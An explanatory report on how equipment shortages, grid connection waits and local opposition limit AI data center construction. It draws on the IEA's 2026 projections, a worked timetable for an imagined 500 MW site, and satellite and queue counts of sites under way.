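# Supply Chain Bottlenecks and Local Opposition as Limits on AI Data Center Construction: The Risks Named in the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026

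## What an AI data center needs before it can run

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects energy statistics and advises its 32 member countries on energy policy. On 19 November 2026 it published its World Energy Outlook 2026, which projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double today's level, as Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The IEA also named four things that could hold construction back: short supply of equipment, late substations and transmission lines, the need for dependable generation, and local opposition. All four matter for AI because companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of specialized chips, which they can't use until they have sites with electricity to run them, even if the chips have already shipped.

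An AI data center holds mainly accelerator chips, which are processors that do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. This section follows an imagined 500-megawatt site from the first idea to the day it switches on, to show what has to happen before an AI data center can run.

### Power and energy

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Both measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. One megawatt for one hour is one megawatt-hour, and a million megawatt-hours is a terawatt-hour (TWh). A site that draws a steady 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

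The imagined site will not draw its full 500 MW all the time. Suppose it averages 80% of that:

500 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 3,504,000 megawatt-hours, or about 3.5 TWh a year.

The IEA's 1,000 TWh would then equal the yearly use of about 285 such sites, although much of it goes to ordinary data centers that run websites, storage and business software. Five hundred megawatts is a normal size for the AI sites now being built. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, reports that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites under construction, which will together need around 50 GW, or an average of roughly 540 MW each.

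Fuel use, emissions and electricity bills depend mostly on total energy use, measured in TWh. Peak demand, measured in GW, matters more for construction because every wire and transformer supplying the site has to carry the highest draw rather than the average. No one can tell from a global TWh figure whether a particular county's grid has room for another 500 MW.

### From power plant to chip

Electricity leaves a power plant's generator at perhaps 20,000 volts, and a transformer next to the plant raises that to several hundred thousand volts for transmission. A transformer consists of two coils of wire around an iron core. Alternating current in the first coil induces a current in the second, and the ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages. Power transformers, the large kind that connect to transmission lines, can weigh hundreds of tons.

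Transmitting power at high voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. Power is voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. At 345,000 volts, a common level for American transmission lines, 500 MW needs about 840 amperes in each of the line's three conductors. At 480 volts, a common level inside large buildings, it would need about 600,000 amperes. The same wire would then lose about half a million times as much energy as heat, and it would melt.

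Near the data center, the line ends in a substation, a fenced yard where transformers and switchgear connect a customer or a district to the high-voltage grid. Switchgear consists of the breakers and switches that control circuits. Breakers cut the current within a fraction of a second of a fault, before it can damage the equipment behind them. Switches let a crew disconnect one piece of equipment for repair while the rest keeps running. Our site might have three 250 MW transformers, so that if one fails, the other two can still carry the full load.

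From the substation, cables carry power across the site at medium voltage, often tens of thousands of volts, to smaller transformers beside each hall. These reduce it to a few hundred volts. Batteries supply power for the seconds between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators, which usually burn diesel. Backing up a full 500 MW takes some 170 generators of about 3 MW each.

The last part of the power path is the server rack, the cabinet that holds the chips. Power supplies there turn alternating current into direct current, and further converters lower the voltage to around one volt at the chip. AI has changed this part of the path most. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households by 2027. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020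 and 2025, and the agency expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, which would make it 44 times the 2020 level. Designers are moving to high-voltage direct current inside the building because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. A rack that draws 500 kilowatts needs 10,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 625 at 800 volts.

Racks this dense also need extensive cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat, and the IEA compares the heat from one such rack to that of 30 natural gas boilers. Removing that heat takes pipes, pumps, chillers and fans, and running this equipment uses more power. If cooling and conversion losses take a fifth as much power as the servers do, the 500 MW site has about 417 MW left for computing.

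The other side effect is that power demand fluctuates. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, and the IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of rated capacity within a second. If the whole imagined site behaved like that, its demand would repeatedly drop and rise by 250 MW. Operators therefore install batteries to smooth demand as well as to provide power in emergencies.

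### From idea to operation

The developer may be a technology company or a specialist firm that will lease the data halls to one. It first looks for a large plot close to a high-voltage line and a fiber-optic route, often with water nearby. It then usually buys an option, the right to buy the land later at a fixed price, so that it can abandon the site at little cost.

The developer then needs permission to build. Local zoning rules determine how land can be used, and a data center on former farmland commonly needs a rezoning or a special permit. This usually requires a public hearing and a vote by elected officials, which is when residents have the most direct say. The diesel generators may also need an air permit.

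Meanwhile, the developer asks the local utility for 500 MW by a certain date. The request joins the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator's permission and equipment to connect. A place in the queue is weak evidence that a project will be built. The requested capacity is also weak evidence of the project's size, because data centers add servers gradually and, as the IEA notes, often start with a larger grid connection than they need.

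The utility's engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and simulate the worst hours of the year, including cases in which a major line or power plant has failed. They check whether any lines would overheat, whether voltages would sag and whether swings in the site's power use would disturb its neighbors. Someone also has to establish that there are enough power plants and storage that operators can count on in the hours of highest need. The studies produce a list of upgrades, with their cost and completion date. A site where the grid has spare capacity needs only a substation, while a site without it may need a new transmission line, perhaps with reinforcements far away.

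A developer who wants power before the scheduled grid connection date has some options. One is a non-firm connection, in which the site gets power sooner and agrees to cut its draw when the grid is short. Another is onsite power, usually from gas turbines or engines. This requires spare capacity because the site has no grid supply to fall back on when a unit breaks down or the load jumps. The IEA calculates that reliable onsite gas power takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves. A site with 500 MW of demand would therefore need 650 to 850 MW of capacity, and gas turbines are themselves scarce.

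If the developer relies on grid power, the utility designs the substation and line, secures a strip of land for the line, obtains permits and builds. The line crosses the property of many owners and sometimes several jurisdictions, so people who live far from the data center may oppose it.

An AI data center also needs power transformers, which manufacturers build to order for a given voltage and design. Switchgear, backup generators and cooling machinery each have their own factories and waiting lists. Some developers order equipment before they hold a permit, accepting the risk that they will have a transformer and no site. AI chips lose value quickly in storage because new generations come out so often, so a sensible buyer wants them to arrive only when the hall is ready. But the buyer can't wait too long to order them, because the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast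 memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to last at least through the end of 2027.

The construction work itself is familiar. Crews pour foundations, put up the halls, fit out the electrical rooms, and install cooling pipes. The floors have to be strong because a single full rack can weigh more than a pickup truck.

Finally, technicians test every breaker, transformer and generator, first individually and then together. When the utility is satisfied, it closes the last breaker and the site is energized, meaning connected to a power supply and able to run. A 500 MW site rarely starts up all at once. Its halls open one after another, and its load rises over months.

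### The critical path

Many of these steps can run at the same time, so the whole project takes much less time than it would if they were done one after another. The opening date depends on what project managers call the critical path, which is the slowest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before.

O'Sullivan gives rough durations of two to three years to build a data center, about twice that for a high-voltage line or a new substation, and 24 to 48 months for delivery of a power transformer. He does not give sources for these figures, so they are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. The following timetable for the 500 MW site uses values within those ranges and guesses for the rest.

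| Step | Can start | Assumed length | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning permission | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 |
| Utility request and grid studies | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 |
| Substation and line | After the studies | 48 months | Month 60 |
| Power transformers, ordered and installed | After the studies | 36 months | Month 48 |
| Data center building | After zoning | 30 months | Month 42 |
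| Chips | Ordered in month 30 | 12 months | Month 42 |
| Final tests and energizing | After all of the above | 3 months | Month 63 |

The lengths add up to 153 months, yet the site opens in month 63. After the first year, three long jobs run in parallel and only the slowest of them counts:

12 + the largest of (48, 36, 30) + 3 = 63 months.

If the builder put up the halls six months faster, the site would still open in month 63. The developer would just wait longer with an expensive empty building, like the finished data centers O'Sullivan describes that stay unpowered because they lack a connection. Similarly, the transformers could arrive a full year late without delaying the opening.

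If the utility finishes the line 12 months sooner, the data center opens 12 months sooner, in month 51. Cutting another 12 months from the line would not change the opening date, because the transformers now arrive last. Relieving one bottleneck helps only until another sets the opening date, so the gain may be small.

A single waiting time is not a reliable measure of how long an AI data center will be delayed. If a four-year wait for a power line and a three-year wait for a transformer begin together, they delay the project by four years, not seven. A long lead time (the time from ordering equipment to its delivery) may cause no delay if the developer ordered early or the power line was going to be late anyway. The same wait can determine when one site opens but make no difference at another 50 miles away that already has a substation.

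The rule is somewhat less strict for a data center that opens in phases. If the existing grid could supply 100 MW without the new line, and the developer could get smaller transformers quickly, the first hall might run from about month 45 and the other 400 MW from month 63. Those 18 months of partial service would be valuable to a company short of computing capacity.

If a county refuses zoning approval, the developer cannot make up for it by completing other steps faster. It can appeal, redraw the plans or move to another county. Moving restarts the timetable at month 0, with a new request and usually a new place at the back of a queue. The developer may still be able to use the transformers it has ordered, provided the voltage at the new site matches.

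## What the IEA's scenarios project and what they assume about delays

The hypothetical 500 MW site opens in month 63 only under certain assumptions about how long each step takes. The IEA must make similar assumptions for the whole world when it projects electricity use in 2030, so its figure of 1,000 TWh already allows for some delay. Reducing that figure to account for scarce transformers and late power lines would probably count the same delays twice.

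### The November 2026 projection

A thousand terawatt-hours would be about 3% of world electricity demand in 2030, according to O'Sullivan. That share is consistent with the IEA's *Electricity 2026* report, which forecast that world consumption would rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would account for about 500 TWh of the 5,400 TWh increase, or 9%.

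O'Sullivan also reports that the IEA expects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI-optimized servers. He doesn't give the starting year or say whether capacity means the rating of the servers or of the whole site, so this figure is less precise than the 1,000 TWh.

The two figures are consistent. At full power all year, 120 GW would use about 1,050 TWh, roughly double the expected growth of 500 TWh, so the new capacity would draw a little under half its rating on average in 2030. That is well below the 80% assumed for the imagined site, but many of the sites in the IEA's total will still be filling up in 2030. A site that opens in November of that year adds its full capacity to the total but hardly any energy use.

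The four risks that the IEA attached to this projection had appeared in its earlier work. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA special report from April 2026, Spencer and Singh (2026) wrote that bottlenecks across energy supply chains had tightened over the past year and that waits for grid connections could reach five to ten years in many places. They also described utilities looking for dispatchable power plants, which operators can turn up on demand, and called "social acceptability" a growing issue as communities pushed back against projects. According to Kitson, the IEA stressed more investment in grids as the remedy in November.

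Kitson reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centers by 2030. Coal would supply nearly half for AI data centers in China, and renewables around 70% for data centers in the European Union. The American projection therefore depends on gas turbines, which Spencer and Singh say could take around five years to deliver. With that wait, a turbine ordered today would arrive in late 2031, so the turbines available for 2030 will mostly be ones already ordered.

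### Stated policies and current policies

The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS), according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). A scenario estimates how much energy the world would use, and from which sources, if governments, companies and technologies behaved in a given way.

The IEA publishes several scenarios. In the World Energy Outlook 2025, the Current Policies Scenario included only policies and regulations already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) covered a broader range, including some policies that governments had proposed but not formally adopted. Argus Media, which reported these definitions, added that none of the scenarios was a forecast.

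Spencer and Singh mention the European Commission's goal of tripling the bloc's data center capacity within five to seven years. Under the 2025 definitions, the IEA leaves such a goal out of the Current Policies Scenario until laws or budgets support it, but can give it some weight in STEPS without assuming that Europe will reach it in full.

A scenario's policy label probably matters less for data centers than for technologies such as electric cars. Governments can speed up permits, and at least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centers by late 2025. But the number of servers in 2030 depends mainly on how much a few companies spend, how many chips factories can make and how soon sites get power. The IEA has to make assumptions about all three that it can't derive from any government's stated policy.

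A scenario is useful for checking whether a set of expectations is consistent. If the world's data centers are to use 1,000 TWh, one can ask how many transformers that requires and whether factories can make them. But the figure has no probability attached, so it is not an IEA forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low. It also isn't evidence that bottlenecks will be mild, because the agency's view of the bottlenecks was an input to the calculation.

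### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

Spencer and Singh explain that the IEA bases its data center figures on the computer industry's records of past server shipments and projections for the next five years, including those of the research firm Omdia. The most important variable is the yearly number of accelerators, because servers that contain them use so much power.

A model of this kind adds each year's shipments to the servers already in use and removes those that owners retire. It then multiplies the rated power of the remaining servers by the share of that power they draw on average. Cooling and conversion losses come on top. Suppose 10 GW of AI servers draw 60% of their rating on average, and the building adds a fifth:

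10 GW × 0.6 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = about 63 TWh a year.

The 60% and the fifth are guesses, but they allow a rough check on the IEA's April 2026 projection, in which around 20 GW of accelerated servers are added each year by 2030. If shipments rise evenly to that level from 10 GW in 2025, manufacturers would ship 80 GW from 2026 through 2030. The last year's 20 GW would run for only half of 2030 on average, so the total would be equivalent to 70 GW running for the full year, using about 440 TWh. The IEA projects around 465 TWh for AI-focused data centers in 2030. The close match is partly luck, since the estimate leaves out older servers that will still be running, but shipments on this scale do imply electricity use of roughly the size the IEA projects.

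Spencer and Singh report that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. This reduces total energy use only if companies buy fewer servers or leave them idle more often, because a busy server still draws as much power. So far, companies have found more work for their servers. Tasks such as video generation and multi-step work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

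The global projection is also more certain than the regional ones. In the Middle East, planned gigawatt-scale sites total about ten times the region's installed data center capacity, and most are at a very early stage. Spencer and Singh point out that delaying or canceling one such project could change the whole outlook for a region like this. Canceling it would barely change the world total, especially if the chips went to another country.

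### Where delays enter the model

In a shipment model, a chip shortage directly reduces the number of servers. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the clearest case. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Even a helium shortage could reduce shipments, because chip factories use the gas for cooling and to prevent contamination. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war in the Middle East damaged production there. The IEA follows these supplies because they affect how many servers can ship.

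Delays in getting power are harder to represent. A simple count of server shipments would treat a server as running even if it sat in a finished building without a grid connection. A late substation lowers the count only if the buyer expects the delay and postpones the order. Otherwise, the modelers have to correct for it.

The IEA takes power delays into account when it chooses its central case. Spencer and Singh state that the case considers bottlenecks in both energy and computer equipment, and they defend it as a balance between strong momentum and "real financial and physical frictions". They give no separate figure for the terawatt-hours that those frictions remove from the projection, so readers cannot compare the allowance for delays with the latest news about transformers.

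The projected slowdown in growth is the best available hint of what the IEA assumes about delays. Data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. The IEA's April projection of 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, requires growth of only about 14% a year. The slowdown is much sharper for AI-focused sites. Their use grew by 50% in 2025, but the projected tripling over five years requires only about 25% a year. If the 50% rate continued to 2030, AI sites alone would use more than 1,100 TWh.

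The IEA's allowance for bottlenecks explains only part of this slowdown. High growth rates usually fall as the base gets larger, and money may run short too. Still, the IEA clearly doesn't assume that the recent boom will continue at the same pace.

### How the projection has moved since April 2025

The IEA published its first special report on the subject, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025. Because so much was uncertain, it set out four cases. In the central Base Case, data centers' electricity use rises from about 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030* (James, 2026) compares that total to nearly all of Japan's electricity use. In the fastest case, Lift-Off, data centers' use triples over the same period, to roughly 1,250 TWh.

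Spencer and Singh kept the four cases in April 2026 but changed how quickly they separate.

| Case | Demand for AI | Delays | Change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Central view of AI development and investment | Energy and chip bottlenecks limit growth | Very little: about 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Lift-Off | Stronger adoption | Bottlenecks ease as factories expand and grid waits shorten | Closer to the Base Case in the near term |
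| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment | Local constraints and power supply problems delay sites | Separates from the Base Case somewhat later |
| High Efficiency | Same as the Base Case | The difference comes from lower energy use per task | Separates from the Base Case somewhat later |

Physical constraints and local concerns lowered the Lift-Off Case toward the Base Case in the near term. The two lower cases stayed close to the Base Case for longer because companies had already committed so much money and were adopting more energy-intensive uses of AI. The IEA became more confident about both the high and low ends of its projections for the next few years. It expects uncertainty to increase after 2030, when new factories and power lines could allow much faster growth.

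The Base Case outlook to 2030 hardly changed from the 2025 edition, even though the leading cloud and AI data center companies announced capital spending of $715 billion for 2026, 75% more than the year before. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides from June (Kauf, 2026), explains that "bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains" were constraining the outlook. The agency judged that these constraints roughly offset the reasons to raise its projection.

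The announced spending may conflict with the projection less than it seems to. The IEA's estimates imply $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers from 2026 through 2030, or $780 billion a year. The $715 billion announced for 2026 is a little below that average, though it covers only the leading companies and some of it will go to things other than data centers. Spending would have to keep rising well beyond the 2026 level to suggest, on its own, that the Base Case is too low. Spencer and Singh also warn that the companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own balance sheets, so growth depends on whether lenders and shareholders remain willing to fund it.

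In November the figure rose to about 1,000 TWh, around 5% above April's 950 TWh. The increase equals four or five months of growth at the projected rate, which is too small to support much of a conclusion when comparing a rounded STEPS figure with a Base Case figure. More importantly, the three projections made over 19 months are within about 6% of one another.

One agency produced all three, largely by the same method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Omdia's shipment projections also match the Base Case, but that is expected because the IEA uses them as an input. The memory estimate is a better test because it starts from what memory factories can produce. Spencer and Singh find its ceiling of 25 GW a year broadly in line with the Base Case.

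The remaining difference between 25 GW and the Base Case's roughly 20 GW arises partly because the figures measure different things. The 25 GW figure is the most that manufacturers could ship through 2027, while the 20 GW figure is what the IEA expects them to ship in 2030, before adding cooling and ordinary servers. New memory factories take about two years to start operating, so the ceiling should be higher by 2030. If it is, something other than memory, such as power, money or demand for AI, would be limiting shipments to 20 GW.

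### Counting each delay once

Developers plan far more data center capacity than the IEA projects. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid had passed 230 GW by January 2026. Data centers made up about three quarters of such requests at the end of 2024. If that share still held, data centers had requested more than 170 GW in Texas, compared with the 120 GW that the IEA reportedly expects worldwide by 2030. Spencer and Singh caution that companies may build only a limited part of what they plan.

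The gap is narrower when measured against a stricter list. Omdia's global list of planned commercial data centers would at least double installed capacity if companies built everything on it, and the IEA projects a doubling of electricity use. This comparison is loose because capacity and electricity use need not grow at the same rate, and the list has no fixed end date. Still, the size of the IEA's discount depends on which list of planned projects its projection is compared with.

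In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid problems put about a fifth of planned data center projects at risk of delay. Subtracting a fifth from the IEA's central projection of 1,000 TWh would count those delays twice, because the IEA had already considered grid delays when it made the projection. The fifth refers to developers' plans, so the subtraction would make sense only from a figure that assumed every project would open on time.

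For each kind of equipment, a reported wait is a reason to lower the Base Case projection only if it is longer than the wait already considered in it. Spencer and Singh put the average wait for a transformer at two to three years and considered that wait when they settled on the Base Case, so a report that transformers take three years is no reason to lower the projection. A typical wait of five years would justify lowering it if transformers were the last thing to arrive at many sites. If the wait fell to one year, the projection might be too low, unless power lines or chips then determined when sites opened.

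It is possible to estimate how much delays beyond the IEA's assumptions would matter. In the November projection, electricity use doubles in about five years, which is growth of roughly 15% a year. If every new site opened six months later than the IEA assumes, data centers would use in 2030 what they would otherwise have used half a year earlier:

1,000 ÷ 2^(0.5 ÷ 5) = about 933 TWh.

If every site were delayed by a year beyond what the IEA already assumes, the total would fall to about 870 TWh. It would fall to 800 TWh if every site were delayed by about 19 months beyond that assumption.

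## What counts of sites show about the gap between plans and construction

Finding out whether data centers are opening later than the IEA assumes requires counting them and checking their dates. Published counts for the United States in 2026 range from about 5 GW to more than 1,000 GW, mostly because they measure different stages of a project.

Announced capacity is what developers have described to the press or investors, and requested capacity is what they have asked a utility to connect. Capacity is under construction once crews have started work at the site. The last stage is energized capacity, and the pipeline is all capacity that has not yet been energized.

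A large project can be scheduled to open in stages, so counting its full capacity as due in the first year can exaggerate delays. Cloudburst, a Texas developer, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025 but promised only the first 50 MW for 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, complain that some public estimates treat the full 1.2 GW as due that year.

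### Four different totals

Announced totals are large because announcing a project costs little. Sightline Climate, which tracks energy projects, found about 190 GW announced worldwide since 2024 at 777 sites larger than 50 MW, according to Construction Owners' *PowerStack newsletter highlights data center delays*. The research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW, apparently for the United States alone. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites this figure and says only 33% of the capacity, or about 80 GW, was under active development. One firm's total for one country can exceed another's for the world because each firm decides what counts as an announcement.

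A few giant proposals can also distort these totals. Fermi America plans a 17 GW site in Amarillo, Texas, equal to about 9% of Sightline's world total. In April 2026, Energy Central reported that the project had no tenant and no buildings, and that satellite tracking had shown little progress since February.

Requests to utilities are larger still. By June 2026, American utilities and grid operators had more than 1,000 GW of requests from large users, about double the level of December 2025, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. There is no good equivalent for the world. The IEA counts more than 2,500 GW waiting for grid connections, but the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* says this includes renewable power plants and storage as well as data centers. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according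 to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

The IEA's count of construction is the broadest, with 93 large AI sites needing around 50 GW, as O'Sullivan reported. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives the same figures. In early 2026, Sightline counted only 5 GW under construction, mostly in the United States. The totals differ largely because Sightline included only capacity due to open in 2026, while the IEA included all the power its sites will need once they are complete, which may take several years.

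Energized capacity is the hardest to compare with the others. The world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW, so their connected capacity must be higher than that. Large AI sites account for a small part of it. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, charts the installed capacity of these sites up to January 2026 on a scale that ends at 8 GW, so the American total was no more than about 8 GW at that date.

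| Stage | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 241 GW, end of 2025 (CleanTechnica) | About 190 GW, early 2026 (Construction Owners) |
| Requested | More than 1,000 GW, June 2026, all large users (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | No separate total for data centers |
| Under construction | About 5 GW due in 2026, a disputed figure (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | About 50 GW when complete, large AI sites, November 2026 (Morales) |
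| Energized | At most about 8 GW, large AI sites, January 2026 (Kauf) | About 55 GW average draw, all data centers, 2025 (IEA) |

The 50 GW under construction in this table is about a quarter of the 190 GW announced. That share is not a completion rate, because many of the other projects are too new to have started.

The IEA's outlook for 2030 includes 120 GW of new capacity, at least 90 GW of it for AI servers. The 50 GW of large sites already under construction could therefore supply a little over half of the AI part, if they all reach full size by then. Smaller sites and projects that have not broken ground would have to supply the rest.

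### Why requests exceed real projects

A company that wants one 500 MW site may ask four utilities for 500 MW each, because it doesn't know which of them can deliver first. The queues then contain 2 GW of requests for 500 MW of real demand. When the company picks a site and drops the other three, a count of cancellations would include 1.5 GW, although the company is still building the full 500 MW it planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe holding land in several places as standard practice for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers.

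Other applicants do not plan to run a data center. Where power is scarce, land with a grid connection, or with one coming soon, is worth far more than land without one, and some firms now specialize in selling or leasing it. A landowner can request several hundred megawatts before looking for a buyer. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas whose first phase was to start in early 2026, while it was still looking for a data center developer and a customer. A year later, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found no further news of it.

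The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has the most extreme queue. Requests from large users rose from about 230 GW in January 2026 to more than 410 GW in April, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW.

Data centers made up over 87% of the Texas requests, or about 357 GW. SemiAnalysis classifies 311 GW of that as phantom demand, which would leave 46 GW, about an eighth. It's hard to know how much to trust that estimate, because the firm sells its data to investors and equipment makers, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that its model is not public. But the requests surely overstate real demand, since filings began to slow once a Texas law required applicants to show control of a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. Even the remaining 46 GW would add more than half to the state's record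 peak demand.

Developers who expect to avoid the connection queue by generating their own power have also mostly not started building the plants. The IEA found 70 GW of onsite power proposed at data centers but only 5.6 GW (8%) under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, an article on the agency's April report.

### How satellite counts work

A satellite count avoids most of these problems because speculators rarely start building. *Methodology*, published by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, is the most detailed account of how to do one. It describes finding sites through news reports, permits and company statements, then checking them against satellite images. Free, low-resolution images show when crews clear the land and put on roofs. Sharper commercial images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, let analysts count the fans on individual cooling units.

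From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse. Analysts distinguish the two by looking for a substation, rows of backup generators and large amounts of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof. They can also estimate the data center's power from the cooling equipment, since its capacity has to match the heat from the chips. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans.

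One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate is 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which allows a check. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute provide one "ton" of cooling, equal to 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW.

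Cooling capacity is a little larger than the power of the computing equipment, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. Epoch AI therefore divides cooling capacity by an overhead factor to estimate the power of the computing equipment. It then estimates the whole site's peak demand by multiplying that figure by 1.2 for hyperscalers or 1.4 for most others. If the overhead were 10%, the Omaha building would have about 191 MW of computing equipment and need about 230 MW in total.

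Few estimates are as close as this one. When Epoch AI compared its model's estimates of computing power with other available figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures, but the institute had tuned the model partly on the same data. Its broader analysis suggests that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, this means a one-in-five chance that the true value is below about 360 MW or above about 700 MW.

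Misidentifying the equipment causes worse errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, far too high for its size. Permits and company reports help catch such mistakes. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and Oracle are developing, Epoch AI compared six estimates for each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

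Errors at single sites partly cancel when analysts add up many sites, but the total still leaves out any sites missing from the data. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range from 30% to 79%. The rest includes many sites under 100 MW and some that no one has reported. Standard Amazon buildings are also hard to assess, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

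The number of sites also depends on how analysts group buildings. Epoch AI's *Data centers* treats buildings with the same operator or hardware owner as one site if they are less than roughly 10 km apart. A stricter rule would split the same total power among more sites, so the IEA's 50 GW is more meaningful than its count of 93 sites. But the 50 GW is partly a guess, because it must include buildings that crews have not started.

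Epoch AI's database lists a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a good chance of completion. It is therefore a poor guide to how many announced projects fail, though it is useful for measuring how fast building goes once it starts. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites take from just over one year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a project can take more than four years, but they count from the purchase of the land. Much of the waiting for permits and grid studies happens before construction starts, so the GlobeSt figures leave it out.

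### Promised and actual opening dates

Sightline has published the most widely quoted comparison of promised and actual dates. It followed 110 projects that developers had planned to open in 2025 and found that 26% were delayed, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Sightline also said that 10% of the projects "quietly shifted" their opening dates back, and blamed power, permitting and construction constraints, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026). If the two groups don't overlap, about 40 of the 110 projects missed their original date.

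The share of projects that are late doesn't measure how long the delays are, because a site that slips from December to January counts the same as one that slips by two years. If 36% of projects were late by an average of one year, the average delay across all projects would be a little over four months. The IEA's projection already allows for some of that delay.

For 2026, Sightline counted 140 projects with 16 GW of capacity and expected 30% to 50% of that capacity to be late. News outlets often repeated this February forecast as though the delays had already happened. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. Sightline also listed equipment shortages and local opposition among the causes of delay. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, adds that some of the projects may never open.

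The forecast is hard to reconcile with Sightline's other numbers. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the 16 GW showed no sign of construction in February, and that building usually takes 12 to 18 months. For half of the 16 GW to open on time, 3 GW would have to come from sites where no one had started work with ten months left in the year, and for 70% to open on time, about 6 GW would. Either the late share would be closer to 70%, or Sightline missed a lot of construction.

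Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction. In their satellite data, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They think Sightline mostly tracks large, publicized projects, many of them from inexperienced developers who are especially likely to be late.

Electricity use gives some support to this criticism. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity in 2025, a record. But data centers' electricity use rose 17% that year, or about 70 TWh, which equals an extra 8 GW running around the clock. Part of the difference would come from older sites filling up with servers and from sites too small for Sightline's list. Still, a complete count of new capacity would probably have been well above 6 GW.

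SemiAnalysis reports that its forecast of hyperscalers' capacity in North America at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for colocation sites, which rent space to other companies, changed by less than 5%. This stability is limited evidence that developers finish on time, because the firm had already assigned the doubtful projects to 2028 or later. A developer could miss its promised date by two years without changing the forecast.

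### A late site and a fast one

Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, has a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. In March 2025 the campus's developer, DataOne, scheduled only four months for part of the work, relying on precast concrete and prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared the company's statements with satellite images.

| Capacity | Promised in March 2025 | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
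| First 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| First 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| First 100 MW | End of 2025 | Only about 25 MW ready in mid-December |

The first public sign of delay came in June, when the July delivery moved to August. Late deliveries from a few suppliers had added two months to the schedule. In September a DataOne executive said the 50 MW building was almost finished, but images from that month show crews lifting only the first half of the chillers onto the roof. Crews were still installing the second half on 15 December. The walls had gone up very quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than the developer had planned.

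The New Jersey building was three to five months behind schedule, yet it took only 10 or 11 months to build, which is fast for the industry. A developer with a more cautious schedule could have built it at the same speed and opened early. Sightline's percentages also depend on how ambitious the original dates were.

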